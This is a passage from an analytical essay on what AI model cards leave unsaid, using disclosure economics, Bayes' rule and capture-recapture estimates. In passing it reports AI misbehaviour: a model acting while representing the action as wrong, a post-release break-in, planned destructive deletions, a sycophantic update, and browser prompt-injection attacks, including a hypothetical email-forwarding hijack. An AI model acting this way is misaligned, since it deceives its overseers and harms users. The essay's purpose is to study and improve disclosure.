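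New testing methods add entries to a list of known limitations even when the model has not become worse. Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos 5 and found signs that the model sometimes represented an action as wrong while carrying it out. A developer without such tools could not have reported this, even if its model did the same. OpenAI describes a similar effect. Its monitor became much better at detecting destructive actions from GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, partly because the model described its planned deletions more openly. OpenAI notes that this reflects greater visibility and not necessarily more deletions.

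Anthropic tried to check the third factor, the share published. It gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to compare them with a draft of the alignment assessment. The model reported that every substantive concern it had found in the discussions also appeared in the draft, with some detail withheld for competitive reasons. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly too favorable. Anthropic built the reviewer, so it was hardly independent. Even a perfect review of this kind could show only whether Anthropic had published what it knew. Seven weeks after the card came out, Anthropic disclosed the break-in, which its testing before release had not found.

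An admitted weakness is better evidence that one model is worse than another when both were tested the same way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured how often instructions hidden in web pages could hijack the model while it used a browser. With the safeguards in place at release, attackers succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview under equivalent safeguards. The attacks and the 129 test environments were the same, so a more thorough search for weaknesses can't explain the difference. In this respect Mythos 5 was weaker than its predecessor, at least until Anthropic could deploy the updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test.

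## What silence in a limitations section means

The card for a translation model might cover French and German and never mention Welsh. The omission could have any of four causes.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| No deficiency | The model translates Welsh well |
| No test | The model makes serious mistakes in Welsh, but the developer never checked, or checked and missed them |
| Withheld | The developer found the mistakes and kept them out of the card |
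| Thought too minor | The developer found the mistakes and decided they weren't worth listing |

A customer in Cardiff sees the same card in all four cases. But the remedies differ, because a duty to disclose known problems would not reveal problems in a language that nobody tested. OpenAI's sycophantic update and the Mythos 5 break-in both involved problems that the developer had not tested for.

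Even people inside a company can find it hard to tell whether it withheld a problem or thought the problem too minor to list, because a developer with a product to sell has a motive to see the product's problems as minor.

### Why programmers admit faults or keep quiet

Programmers have practical reasons to write down problems in their code. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* surveyed 222 people with experience of open-source projects. Nearly 90% had left a note about a security weakness in a comment, an issue tracker or a similar place, although a third of all respondents did so only rarely.

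Most of those who had left such notes said they considered security important or hoped to prevent harm. Fewer agreed that their workplace expected the notes, and fewer still that anyone there recognised the effort. When asked an open question about other motives, 51 said they wanted to help collaborators find and fix weak code, 40 to encourage good security habits, and 10 to remind themselves.

The respondents split evenly on whether the notes create risks. When the researchers asked what the risks might be, 131 answers concerned attackers using the notes to find a project's weak points. Another 38 concerned wrong or unclear notes that lead developers to look for problems that don't exist. The researchers invited everyone to name a risk, including those who had just said they saw little danger, so the respondents who mentioned attackers would not necessarily keep quiet.

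The survey also had no question about how often people noticed a weakness but didn't record it. The 10% who had never written such a note may have chosen not to record weaknesses they noticed, or may never have noticed any.

In companies, fear of admitting responsibility also discourages developers from writing comments that admit debt, even though company guidelines may call for them. Researchers found this by interviewing 10 developers and then surveying 52 from industry and 49 from open-source projects. The two groups wrote very similar comments, which is somewhat reassuring about the comments that exist but doesn't show how many more the industry developers would have written if they had felt safe.

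### What AI developers leave out

Testing and disclosure tend to go together in the cards of open models. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined Hugging Face models for which they could find both model size and training data size. The abstract gives the number of models as 7,902, but the analysis uses 7,092, probably because two digits were swapped. About 23% of the models had a documented evaluation, and 8% had documentation of risks, biases or limitations.

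The researchers found that models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks, after adjusting for team size, popularity and other factors. Without that adjustment, roughly 14% of models with an evaluation had documented risks, compared with 6% of those without. Even among developers who reported testing their model, about six in seven wrote nothing about its risks. Many had probably measured only accuracy and knew little about biases or harmful output, so their silence doesn't show that they were hiding something.

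For 789 of these models, the researchers also had results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. The tests ranged from school science questions to a check on whether the model repeats common falsehoods. Among these models, the better performers documented risks less often. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher had 53% lower odds of documenting them. Starting from the group's overall rate of about 9%, that would be a drop to about 4%.

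Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that a narrow focus on performance can undermine accountability. Better models may simply have fewer problems to report, but a high average score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased or hard to misuse. The estimate is also fragile, because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, and the researchers used them to estimate the effects of two dozen factors at once.

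They also found that models trained on medical, legal or financial data were not significantly more likely to have documented risks, so readers can't assume that developers disclose more when more is at stake. Companies on the leaderboard documented risks less often than other developers, which would fit the fear of admitting responsibility, although the larger sample showed no clear difference.

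The 17 developers Tang and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons. Some had not looked for certain problems. One had tested a model for gender, race and age bias because the test was easy to add to his code, but not for hallucinations (invented facts), because he rarely saw companies use such tests. Another called bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document. An academic team had tried out its model informally but didn't know how often it hallucinated, so its documentation could only warn that such models tend to hallucinate. A generic caveat can therefore mean that nobody has measured the problem.

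Other developers could have disclosed more but chose not to. One at a start-up thought that measuring hallucinations or bias was technically possible, but his company wanted to promote the model's efficiency first. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". A third saw no need to report bias from a published dataset because "we already know what is being introduced", but a customer who has never heard of the dataset won't be familiar with its bias.

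Seventeen interviews can't establish how common each reason is, and people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they hid a fault. But the interviews suggest that readers seldom reward candour. One developer had documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another said most people approved of his team's section but didn't find it necessary.

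### The argument that silence is bad news

In 1981, two economists argued that buyers should take a seller's silence as a bad sign. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but can't lie, because buyers will eventually open the box and can hold the seller to the number on the label.

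Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have truthfully written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A seller who understands this does best to disclose the exact number, even when it is low.

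Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of information about a product and can conceal any of them but falsify none. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable. The result holds if communication costs nothing and buyers can tell when the salesman has left something out.

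If this argument held, the customer in Cardiff should assume that the model's Welsh is terrible, but AI documentation seldom meets the conditions for it to apply. Grossman limits the argument to statements that an outsider can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond, and excludes vague ones, such as a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Similarly, an outsider can more easily check a published error rate on a public test than a general assurance that a model is safe.

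The argument also requires buyers to respond to silence by paying less or going elsewhere. The developers in Tang and colleagues' study saw little sign of that. If readers don't mind an empty limitations section, the developer of a good model gains nothing by filling it in, so the argument fails at its first step.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, identified a more basic problem, which is that Grossman assumes buyers know the seller has counted the apples. If some sellers haven't counted, an unlabelled box might come from a seller who doesn't know what is in it. Buyers will then pay something for unlabelled boxes, so a seller who has counted and found very few apples can leave the box unlabelled and pass for one who never counted.

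AI developers often don't know whether a model has a particular limitation, because a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than anyone could test. Ignorance is therefore a believable explanation for almost any gap in a model or system card. How much a reader can infer from silence depends heavily on how likely the developer was to know about the limitation.

### How much silence should change a reader's estimate

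Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that, before opening the card, a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the model has a serious deficiency in one area. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the developer knows and, if so, a 60% chance that the developer discloses it. Suppose also that developers never report deficiencies that don't exist, and write nothing about areas where they found no problem.

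The developer discloses 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of real deficiencies and is silent about the other 58%. After finding nothing in the card, the reader should estimate the chance of a deficiency as:

(0.40 × 0.58) ÷ (0.40 × 0.58 + 0.60) = 0.232 ÷ 0.832 = 28%

If the developer has barely tested the area, the chance that it knows about a deficiency there might be only 10%. It would then disclose only 6% of the deficiencies, and silence would lower the estimated chance of a deficiency from 40% to 38.5%. The table shows the same calculation as counts for 1,000 areas of each kind.

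| | Well tested (70% known) | Barely tested (10% known) |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency disclosed | 168 | 24 |
| Silence: deficiency known but left out | 112 | 16 |
| Silence: deficiency unknown | 120 | 360 |
| Silence: no deficiency | 600 | 600 |
| **Chance of a deficiency, given silence** | **232 of 832 (28%)** | **376 of 976 (38.5%)** |

The row for known deficiencies combines those the developer withheld with those it thought too minor to list, because a reader can't separate them. In the well-tested areas, they make up nearly half of the deficiencies that the limitations section doesn't mention. If the developer disclosed everything it knew, the estimate for those areas would fall from 28% to 17%. In the barely tested areas, it would fall only to 37.5%, because the developer knows of so few deficiencies there.

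In this example silence is mildly good news, which seems to contradict Grossman and Milgrom. Grossman's seller labels a full box as full, so a missing label is suspicious. The developer in the example publishes only bad results, so most of the areas it doesn't mention are sound.

Real developers publish many good results. Suppose the developer has also tested 70% of the areas that have no deficiency and reports reassuring results for some of them. The chance that an area the developer doesn't mention has a deficiency then depends on how many of these results are reported.

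| Share of good results that the developer publishes | Well tested | Barely tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 38.5% |
| 60% (the same as for deficiencies) | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 51% | 41% |

When the developer publishes good and bad results equally often, the reader learns nothing from silence and the estimate stays at 40%. When it publishes good results more readily than bad ones, silence suggests a deficiency. If the developer had tested every area and published every good result, any silence would mean a deficiency, as Grossman argued. But in areas the developer barely tested, silence hardly moves the estimate in either direction, which is Dye's objection.

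The inputs here are guesses, as they would be for a real card, but a reader can still compare an omission with the rest of the card. If a card gives error rates for 30 languages but leaves out Welsh, which the company advertises, the gap should raise suspicion. If the card has no results for individual languages at all, the missing Welsh figure means very little. A list of the tests the developer ran is useful even without results, because it shows readers which omissions can't be due to ignorance.

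### The quiet parts of LLM software

The same question arises when researchers treat a lack of code comments as a sign of low risk. Selvanayagam and colleagues sorted admissions of technical debt from projects built around language models by the stage of development the code belonged to.

| Stage | Share of admissions |
|---|---|
| Deployment and monitoring | 30% |
| General infrastructure | 24% |
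| Pretraining (the main training run) | 23% |
| Data preparation | 10% |
| Evaluation | 8% |
| Alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) | 4% |

The researchers attribute the low figures for alignment and evaluation to short jobs, modest computing needs and scripts that developers can change independently. They conclude that debt in these stages is generally less critical, and that teams can work faster there with little technical risk.

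The figures don't support that much. They are shares of all admissions, and the study doesn't report how much code belongs to each stage. If alignment scripts make up 4% of the code, then 4% of admissions is proportionate. The numbers are also small, since 4% of the 211 real admissions in the hand-checked sample is about eight.

Developers may also be less likely to notice faults in alignment code. When a server runs out of memory, its users see it fail. A mistake in alignment training might make a model slightly too agreeable, and perhaps nobody would trace that to the code. Suppose deployment and alignment code contained the same number of faults, but developers noticed 75% of those in deployment and 10% of those in alignment. If they wrote comments about the same share of the faults they noticed in each, deployment would have 7.5 times as many admissions, which is the ratio of 30% to 4%.

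Gaps in evaluation code have wider effects than their 8% share suggests. One of the study's examples is "TODO: add ROUGE metric". ROUGE is a common measure of how well a model summarises text. Until someone adds it, the team is less likely to notice that the model's summaries have got worse, so the fact that the team lists no problems with summaries is weaker evidence that there are none. In the Bayes example, debt in evaluation code lowers the chance that the team knows about deficiencies everywhere else.

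Selvanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that counting admissions misses debt that nobody has admitted and probably underestimates the total. That caveat matters most in the stages where they found the fewest comments.

### How legal duties change the incentives

A law can make silence more informative by requiring developers to test, which raises the chance that they know about a deficiency, or by requiring them to disclose what they know. Current rules do some of both, mainly for extreme risks.

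The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to evaluate them for severe risks, including cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control. They send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The AI Office may therefore already know about something that a public card leaves out.

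The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their limitations. Most free and open-source models are exempt, so the requirement does little about the empty cards on Hugging Face.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report for each new model, covering topics such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require a list of ordinary limitations, so a company could comply fully without disclosing, for example, that its model invents legal citations.

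SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. This should make published reassurances more reliable. It may also lead lawyers to cut reassurances that the evidence only partly supports, which would leave more areas unmentioned for harmless reasons.

The US Federal Trade Commission has broader powers because its authority over deceptive practices covers misleading omissions as well as false claims, and isn't limited to catastrophes. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly demanded documents on incidents and safeguards. An investigation isn't a finding that either company misled anyone, but withholding a known problem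 is riskier if investigators can compare a company's internal records with its public statements.

However, a penalty for withholding doesn't always produce more disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who owes buyers damages if someone later discovers that the seller hid bad news. Suppose a product is worth $60 but sells for $100 because the seller keeps quiet about a fault. If the seller has a 25% chance of getting caught and would then owe twice the $40 overpayment, the expected cost of hiding the fault is $20, which is less than the $40 gain.

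In Dye's model, higher damages can even lead sellers to disclose less often. Buyers know they may receive compensation if the seller misled them, so they will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. Dye finds this effect for a wide range of values.

This second effect requires damages paid to buyers in proportion to their losses, so it wouldn't apply to the penalties under SB 53. The simple comparison of costs and gains still applies. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, although the bad publicity could cost far more.

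In Dye's model, the seller can't influence the chance of learning about the fault, but a real company can lower it by testing less. A company that never runs a test has no bad result to disclose or for investigators to find in its files. Duties that apply only to known problems could therefore encourage companies to test less, which produces the least informative kind of silence. The EU code guards against this by requiring tests for severe risks, but no comparable requirement covers most of the everyday failures users meet.

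### When withholding details is reasonable

If a card gave the exact wording that bypasses a model's safeguards, attackers could copy it. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* warns that if developers discuss a weakness in public before privately alerting a project's maintainers, attackers could exploit it. Many commercial products include open-source code, so the damage could spread well beyond the project.

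This argument covers only failures that someone could exploit. Knowing that a model translates Welsh badly would not help anyone attack a hospital, so there is no security reason to omit it. A company may be justified in leaving out how it built its training data to protect a trade secret, but that rarely justifies hiding the resulting errors from people who will rely on the model.

A developer can usually disclose even an exploitable weakness without explaining how to exploit it. SB 53 allows companies to remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Describing a removal this way meets Milgrom's condition that the audience can tell when something is missing.

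Suppose a developer finds a way to hide instructions in a web page so that its browsing agent forwards the user's emails. The developer could state in the card that such attacks work, how often they succeeded in tests, and that it has given the details to outside testers and will publish them after a fix. This disclosure may encourage some attackers to look for the weakness, but users would know not to let the agent read unfamiliar websites while it has access to their email.

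## Estimating how many deficiencies are on no list

A card on its own gives readers some idea of how likely an unmentioned area is to be deficient, but not of how many deficiencies the card omits. A second list, compiled by someone else, makes a rough estimate of that number possible. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology, where it is used to estimate how many animals live in a place without catching them all.

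Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 50, and 10 of them have marks. Marked fish are a fifth of the second catch, so they are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which would put the total at around 500. For an AI model, the first catch is the deficiencies listed on the card, the second is the deficiencies outside testers found, and the marked fish in the second catch are the deficiencies on both lists.

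### The two formulas

Let n₁ be the number of deficiencies on the card, n₂ the number the testers found, m the number on both lists, and N the unknown total. If the testers were as likely to find an admitted deficiency as an unadmitted one, the card's share of their findings should roughly equal its share of all deficiencies:

m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

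N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Since m ÷ n₂ is the card's coverage, the estimate is simply the number of admitted deficiencies divided by coverage.

In this invented example, a card lists 20 deficiencies, testers find 15, and 6 are on both lists.

| | Found by testers | Missed by testers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the card | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not on the card | 9 | *21* | *30* |
| **Total** | **15** | ***35*** | ***50*** |

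The figures in italics are estimates. The list of 20 deficiencies includes 6 of the 15 on the other list, or 40%. If it includes the same share of all deficiencies, the total is 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50. The two lists together contain 29 different deficiencies, which leaves about 21 on neither.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the lists are short, and if they share nothing it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

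N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16) ÷ 7 − 1 = 47

By this estimate, 18 deficiencies are on no list. The variance is:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)] = (21 × 16 × 14 × 9) ÷ (49 × 8) = 108

The standard error is the square root of that, about 10.

The estimates of 18 and 21 differ only because they come from different formulas, and the real uncertainty is much wider. Two standard errors either side of 47 gives a range of about 26 to 68, but the low end is impossible because 29 deficiencies are already known. A common alternative calculates the range on a logarithmic scale, which keeps it from falling below the known number, and gives a 95% range of roughly 6 to 51 deficiencies on no list. Even if every assumption holds, two lists of this length aren't enough to distinguish a card with a few gaps from one that omits most of the problems.

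### How the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a deficiency's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Testers who start from the card make the overlap too large. The overlap can also be too small when the developer and the testers use methods suited to different faults, such as automated tests of factual accuracy and manual attempts to get past the safeguards. The lists then share little even if the model has few problems.

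Here is the same example with 20 admissions and 15 findings, but different overlaps.

| On both lists | Possible reason | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Standard error | On no list (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Testers started from the card | 30 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | Independent lists | 50 | 47 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | Methods suited to different faults | 150 | 111 | 47 | 78 |

The standard error is smallest in the top row, so testers who copy from the card produce an estimate that is too low but looks unusually precise.

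Two groups' findings can also stop being independent without the groups communicating. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of academic peer review, found that reviews of the same paper have overlapped more in content since language models became common, even when a detector did not flag them as AI-written. If a developer and an outside tester both use language models to look for faults, they may find and miss the same ones.

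Another assumption is that every deficiency is equally likely to be found. In practice, some are obvious and others obscure. Suppose a model has 100 deficiencies, and the developer and the testers each find 80% of the 20 obvious ones and 5% of the 80 obscure ones. Each list will have about 20 entries, and about 13 will be on both, nearly all of them obvious. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31. The lists contain about 27 different deficiencies, so the estimate implies that about four are on neither list, when the true number is about 73.

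A deficiency that neither side could have found doesn't affect the estimate. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tried the kind of exercise in which the model later acted recklessly. If outside testers hadn't tried it either, comparing the two lists would have given no sign of the problem.

Only one of the lists has to give every deficiency an equal chance of being included. If testers could draw their findings at random from all the model's deficiencies, it wouldn't matter that the developer had found mainly the obvious ones. Nobody can do that exactly, but testers will come closer if they sample tasks from ordinary use without looking at the card than if they go straight to well-known weaknesses.

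The third assumption is that the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same deficiency. A missed match lowers the overlap and raises the estimate, while a false match does the reverse. Broad categories produce many false matches, as in Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of incidents with company filings. Matching by software doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, the measured overlap varied between 10.9% and 14.8% depending on which language model grouped the same critiques. If the overlap between two lists varied that much, the highest Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 36% larger than the lowest.

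Entries that describe no real deficiency also cause errors. If the card in the example had four extra false entries that were not on the other list, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 50 to 60. False entries that appear on both lists usually lower the estimate, because they look like recaptures. False entries are a practical risk with AI testers. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist.

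The estimate also requires both lists to describe the same version of the model. If an update fixes some old faults and introduces new ones between the two rounds of testing, the lists overlap less and the estimate will tend to exceed the number of deficiencies in either version.

### One set of code, two very different answers

The security comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues shows how much the matching rule can matter. Developers' comments described 33 types of weakness and scanning tools reported 24, with four types in common. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 33 × 24 ÷ 4 = 198 types. Chapman's estimator gives 169, with a standard error of 57. The two sources together identified 53 types, so by these estimates between 116 and 145 would be on neither list.

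Matching by function instead gives a very different estimate. Comments flagged 135 functions and tools flagged 114, all of which were among the 135. Both formulas therefore estimate a total of 135 functions, with none missed by both comments and tools, and a standard error of zero.

The second result is meaningless because the researchers ran the tools only on functions that already had a security comment. The tools could not flag a function outside the first list, so the overlap was bound to be complete. The same problem arises in a milder form when testers of an AI model start from the limitations listed in its card.

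The estimate of 198 is probably too high, at least for the weaknesses that comments and tools can reveal, because developers tend to notice different types from those that tools detect. The catalogue also has separate entries for weaknesses that the researchers considered closely related, such as "heap inspection" (failing to clear sensitive data from memory) and a broader entry on poor control of a resource over its lifetime. Counting four more such pairs as matches would halve the estimate to 99.

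### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects in a program and see what share of them the testers find. Critics later objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones, which makes the estimate too low. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester.

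Researchers at Bell Labs later applied the idea to inspections, in which several people independently read a document or piece of code and report the defects they see. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand and colleagues checked the estimates using eight requirements documents, containing between 15 and 29 known defects, that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. For each document, they formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects. For pairs of inspectors, the median Lincoln–Petersen estimate was 45% too low, and 27 of the 139 pairs produced no estimate.

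Briand and colleagues tried correcting for this known error and found that it didn't work for pairs. If estimates from two lists are typically 45% too low, this kind of correction would raise the 50 in the invented example to about 91. In their study, it brought the median error close to zero but roughly tripled the variance. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been moderately low were now too high.

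In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections to find out when the estimates go wrong. Each simulated document had 30 defects, some easy to find and some hard. In the runs below, each of two equally skilled inspectors had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one.

| Hard defects, out of 30 | Median error of Chapman's estimate | Runs with no Lincoln–Petersen estimate, out of 1,000 |
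|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3% | 2 |
| 10 | −33% | 10 |
| 20 | −57% | 103 |
| 30 | −85% | 924 |

Chapman's estimate was almost exactly right when all the defects were easy to find, and got worse as more of them were hard. The error in the last row has a different cause. All 30 defects were equally hard to find, which fits the method's assumption of equal difficulty, but the inspectors found so few that they seldom had any in common. Chapman's formula still produces a number then, and a reader might mistake it for a reliable estimate.

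El-Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless recommended Chapman's formula for two inspectors, because a manager usually needs only to decide whether to inspect a document again. Suppose a document has 30 defects, inspectors find 20, and the company requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low would put the total at 24 and the share found at 83%. The true share is 67%, which also meets the requirement, so the manager would be right to approve the document.

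The same reasoning applies to a card. If the estimate is wrong mainly because some faults are obvious and others obscure, it is more likely to be too low than too high. An estimate of 18 missing deficiencies would then be a good reason to keep testing, and even an estimate of two would be a poor reason to stop.

More lists help. Briand and colleagues considered no estimator accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form starts with the number of different deficiencies found and adds a correction based on those that only one team reported:

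N ≈ deficiencies found + (found by one team only) × (teams − 1) ÷ teams

If four teams found 29 deficiencies between them, and 16 of those were each found by only one team, the estimated total would be 29 + 16 × ¾ = 41. When many deficiencies are found by only one team, a fifth team would probably find more.

Other results have been more encouraging. In *Estimating the number of components with defects*, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues estimated how many parts of a software product would have defects after release, and concluded that capture–recapture and similar methods "work quite well". That is an easier task than counting individual defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most software studies had evaluated the method and that a majority recommended the jackknife. It called for more practical use. *Effective Automated Decision Support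 for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) later applied the method to bug reports from crowdworkers, treating successive samples of reports as captures to predict the total number of bugs.

### Uses in AI testing

No published study appears to have used capture–recapture to estimate what is missing from a model or system card, or to combine the results of separate red teams (testers who deliberately try to make a model fail). In the closest attempt, *Context Engineering* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to two reviews of AI-assisted work, one of which had found 12 defects and the other none. The estimate was (0 + 1)(12 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 12. When one list is empty, the formula always returns the length of the other, so this result is not evidence that the first review found everything.

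Recent work on AI more often asks how likely the next use of a system is to reveal a new kind of failure. The classic answer is the Good–Turing estimate:

Chance of a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ sessions tested

If a developer tests a coding agent in 1,000 sessions and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 1.2%. The number of kinds that remain is still unknown, because the 1.2% could come from one fairly common failure that testing missed or from thousands of very rare ones.

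Developers are likely to check this figure repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was lower than one based on Good–Turing without this protection, and therefore more informative.

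The basic method requires test sessions that resemble real use, although Li and colleagues also show how to adjust for a known difference between the two. Red-team results don't qualify without such an adjustment, because red teams deliberately look for unusual failures. Public bug reports are also unsuitable, because they record that someone reported a defect, not how many users encountered it (*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, 2026). Developers have the session records. If a card gave the number of sessions and the number of failures seen exactly once, readers could do the division themselves.

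A low result would still offer only limited reassurance, because it measures how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do. A developer that stopped testing once the chance of a new failure fell below one in 1,000 could easily release a model without having seen a failure as rare as the break-ins Anthropic found, which occurred in about one run in 23,500.

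## Following an admitted deficiency to its repair

When a limitation appears in one model's card and is missing from the next, the developer may not have fixed it, judging by research on code comments. Developers remove many admissions of technical debt without repairing anything, and some repairs leave the admission in place.

### Tracing a comment to its removal

A program can use a project's version history to find the commits that added and removed a comment, but recognising a comment that someone has edited or moved is harder. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, checked 1,983 comments that earlier researchers had recorded as removed from methods in five Java projects. In 292 cases (15%), the admission was still there. Developers had reworded 224 of these comments (for example, from "TODO improve it" to "TODO need to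 be improved") and had moved the others or renamed their files. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers identified reworded admissions with Potdar and Shihab's 62 phrases, which miss most admissions.

Comments still in the code when a study ends cause a different problem. Suppose a project has had ten admissions. Developers removed two after 100 days and two after 300 days. When the study ended, three more were only 200 days old, and the last three were still there after 1,000 days.

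The four removed comments lasted 200 days on average, but that figure ignores the six still open. Dividing four by ten gives a removal rate of 40%, but this treats the three young comments as if nobody would ever remove them. Survival analysis uses what is known about each comment for as long as researchers could observe it. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the share of comments that survive each removal date and multiplies these shares together:

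Share surviving past day 300 = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 2/5) = 48%

Only five comments count on day 300, because two were already gone and three were less than 300 days old. So about half of the comments last longer than 300 days. The method assumes that young comments will last as long as older ones, which may be wrong if a team has recently become stricter.

Selvanayagam and colleagues used this method on their three groups of projects. Half of the admissions were gone after 553 days in LLM software, 401 days in older machine-learning software, and 776 days in other software.

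### Why removal rates differ so much

*Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (Li, Soliman and Avgeriou, 2020) reports that developers in Potdar and Shihab's original study eventually removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of admissions, depending on the project. Later studies report a wider range.

| Study | What the rate covers | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | Comments in each of four projects | 26.3% to 63.5% |
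| Zampetti and colleagues | Comments in each of five Java projects | 31% to 85% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Admissions in 49 Java projects combined | Under 39% |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | All admissions in 159 LLM projects | 49.1% |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | The first admission in each file of those projects | 4.2% |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between projects. Among the five Java projects, developers had removed 85% of the comments in Log4j but only 31% in Hadoop. The rest comes from differences in what each study counted.

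Chowdhury and colleagues found that more than 61% of admissions remained in the code, even after leaving out methods less than two years old. Of the admissions that developers removed, 20% had lasted more than 1,000 days. Earlier studies treated a comment as removed when they could no longer find its method or file, even if someone had only renamed it. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided many of these false removals by using CodeShovel, a tool that follows methods through such changes.

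Their study also appears to start from methods that existed in a recent snapshot of each project, which would leave out deleted methods and could change the result a great deal. In Zampetti and colleagues' five projects, about 60 of every 100 comments had disappeared, roughly 26 of them because someone deleted the surrounding code. Without those 26, 40 of the remaining 74 comments (54%) were still there, which is not far from 61%.

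The 61% is not typical of individual projects either. Only a fifth of the 49 projects had an unresolved share above 60%, and three projects (HBase, Flink and ArgoUML) contained 43% of all the methods with admissions.

The 4.2% removal rate for LLM software is harder to accept, and it is poor evidence for Selvanayagam and colleagues' conclusion that the first debt in a file is nearly permanent. If developers had removed only 1,628 of the 38,417 first admissions, the other 36,789 should still be in the code, but the code now contains just 19,875 flagged comments of any kind. The study may have counted identical comments only once, which would explain part of the gap. It may also have missed comments that disappeared when someone deleted a whole file. The other two groups of projects show the same mismatch.

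### Removal without repair

After discarding the false removals, Zampetti and colleagues had 1,691 comments that had really gone. They compared the code just before and just after each removal. (A class is a group of related methods, usually in its own file.)

| What happened to the code | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Someone deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
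| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| The method changed | 779 | 46% |

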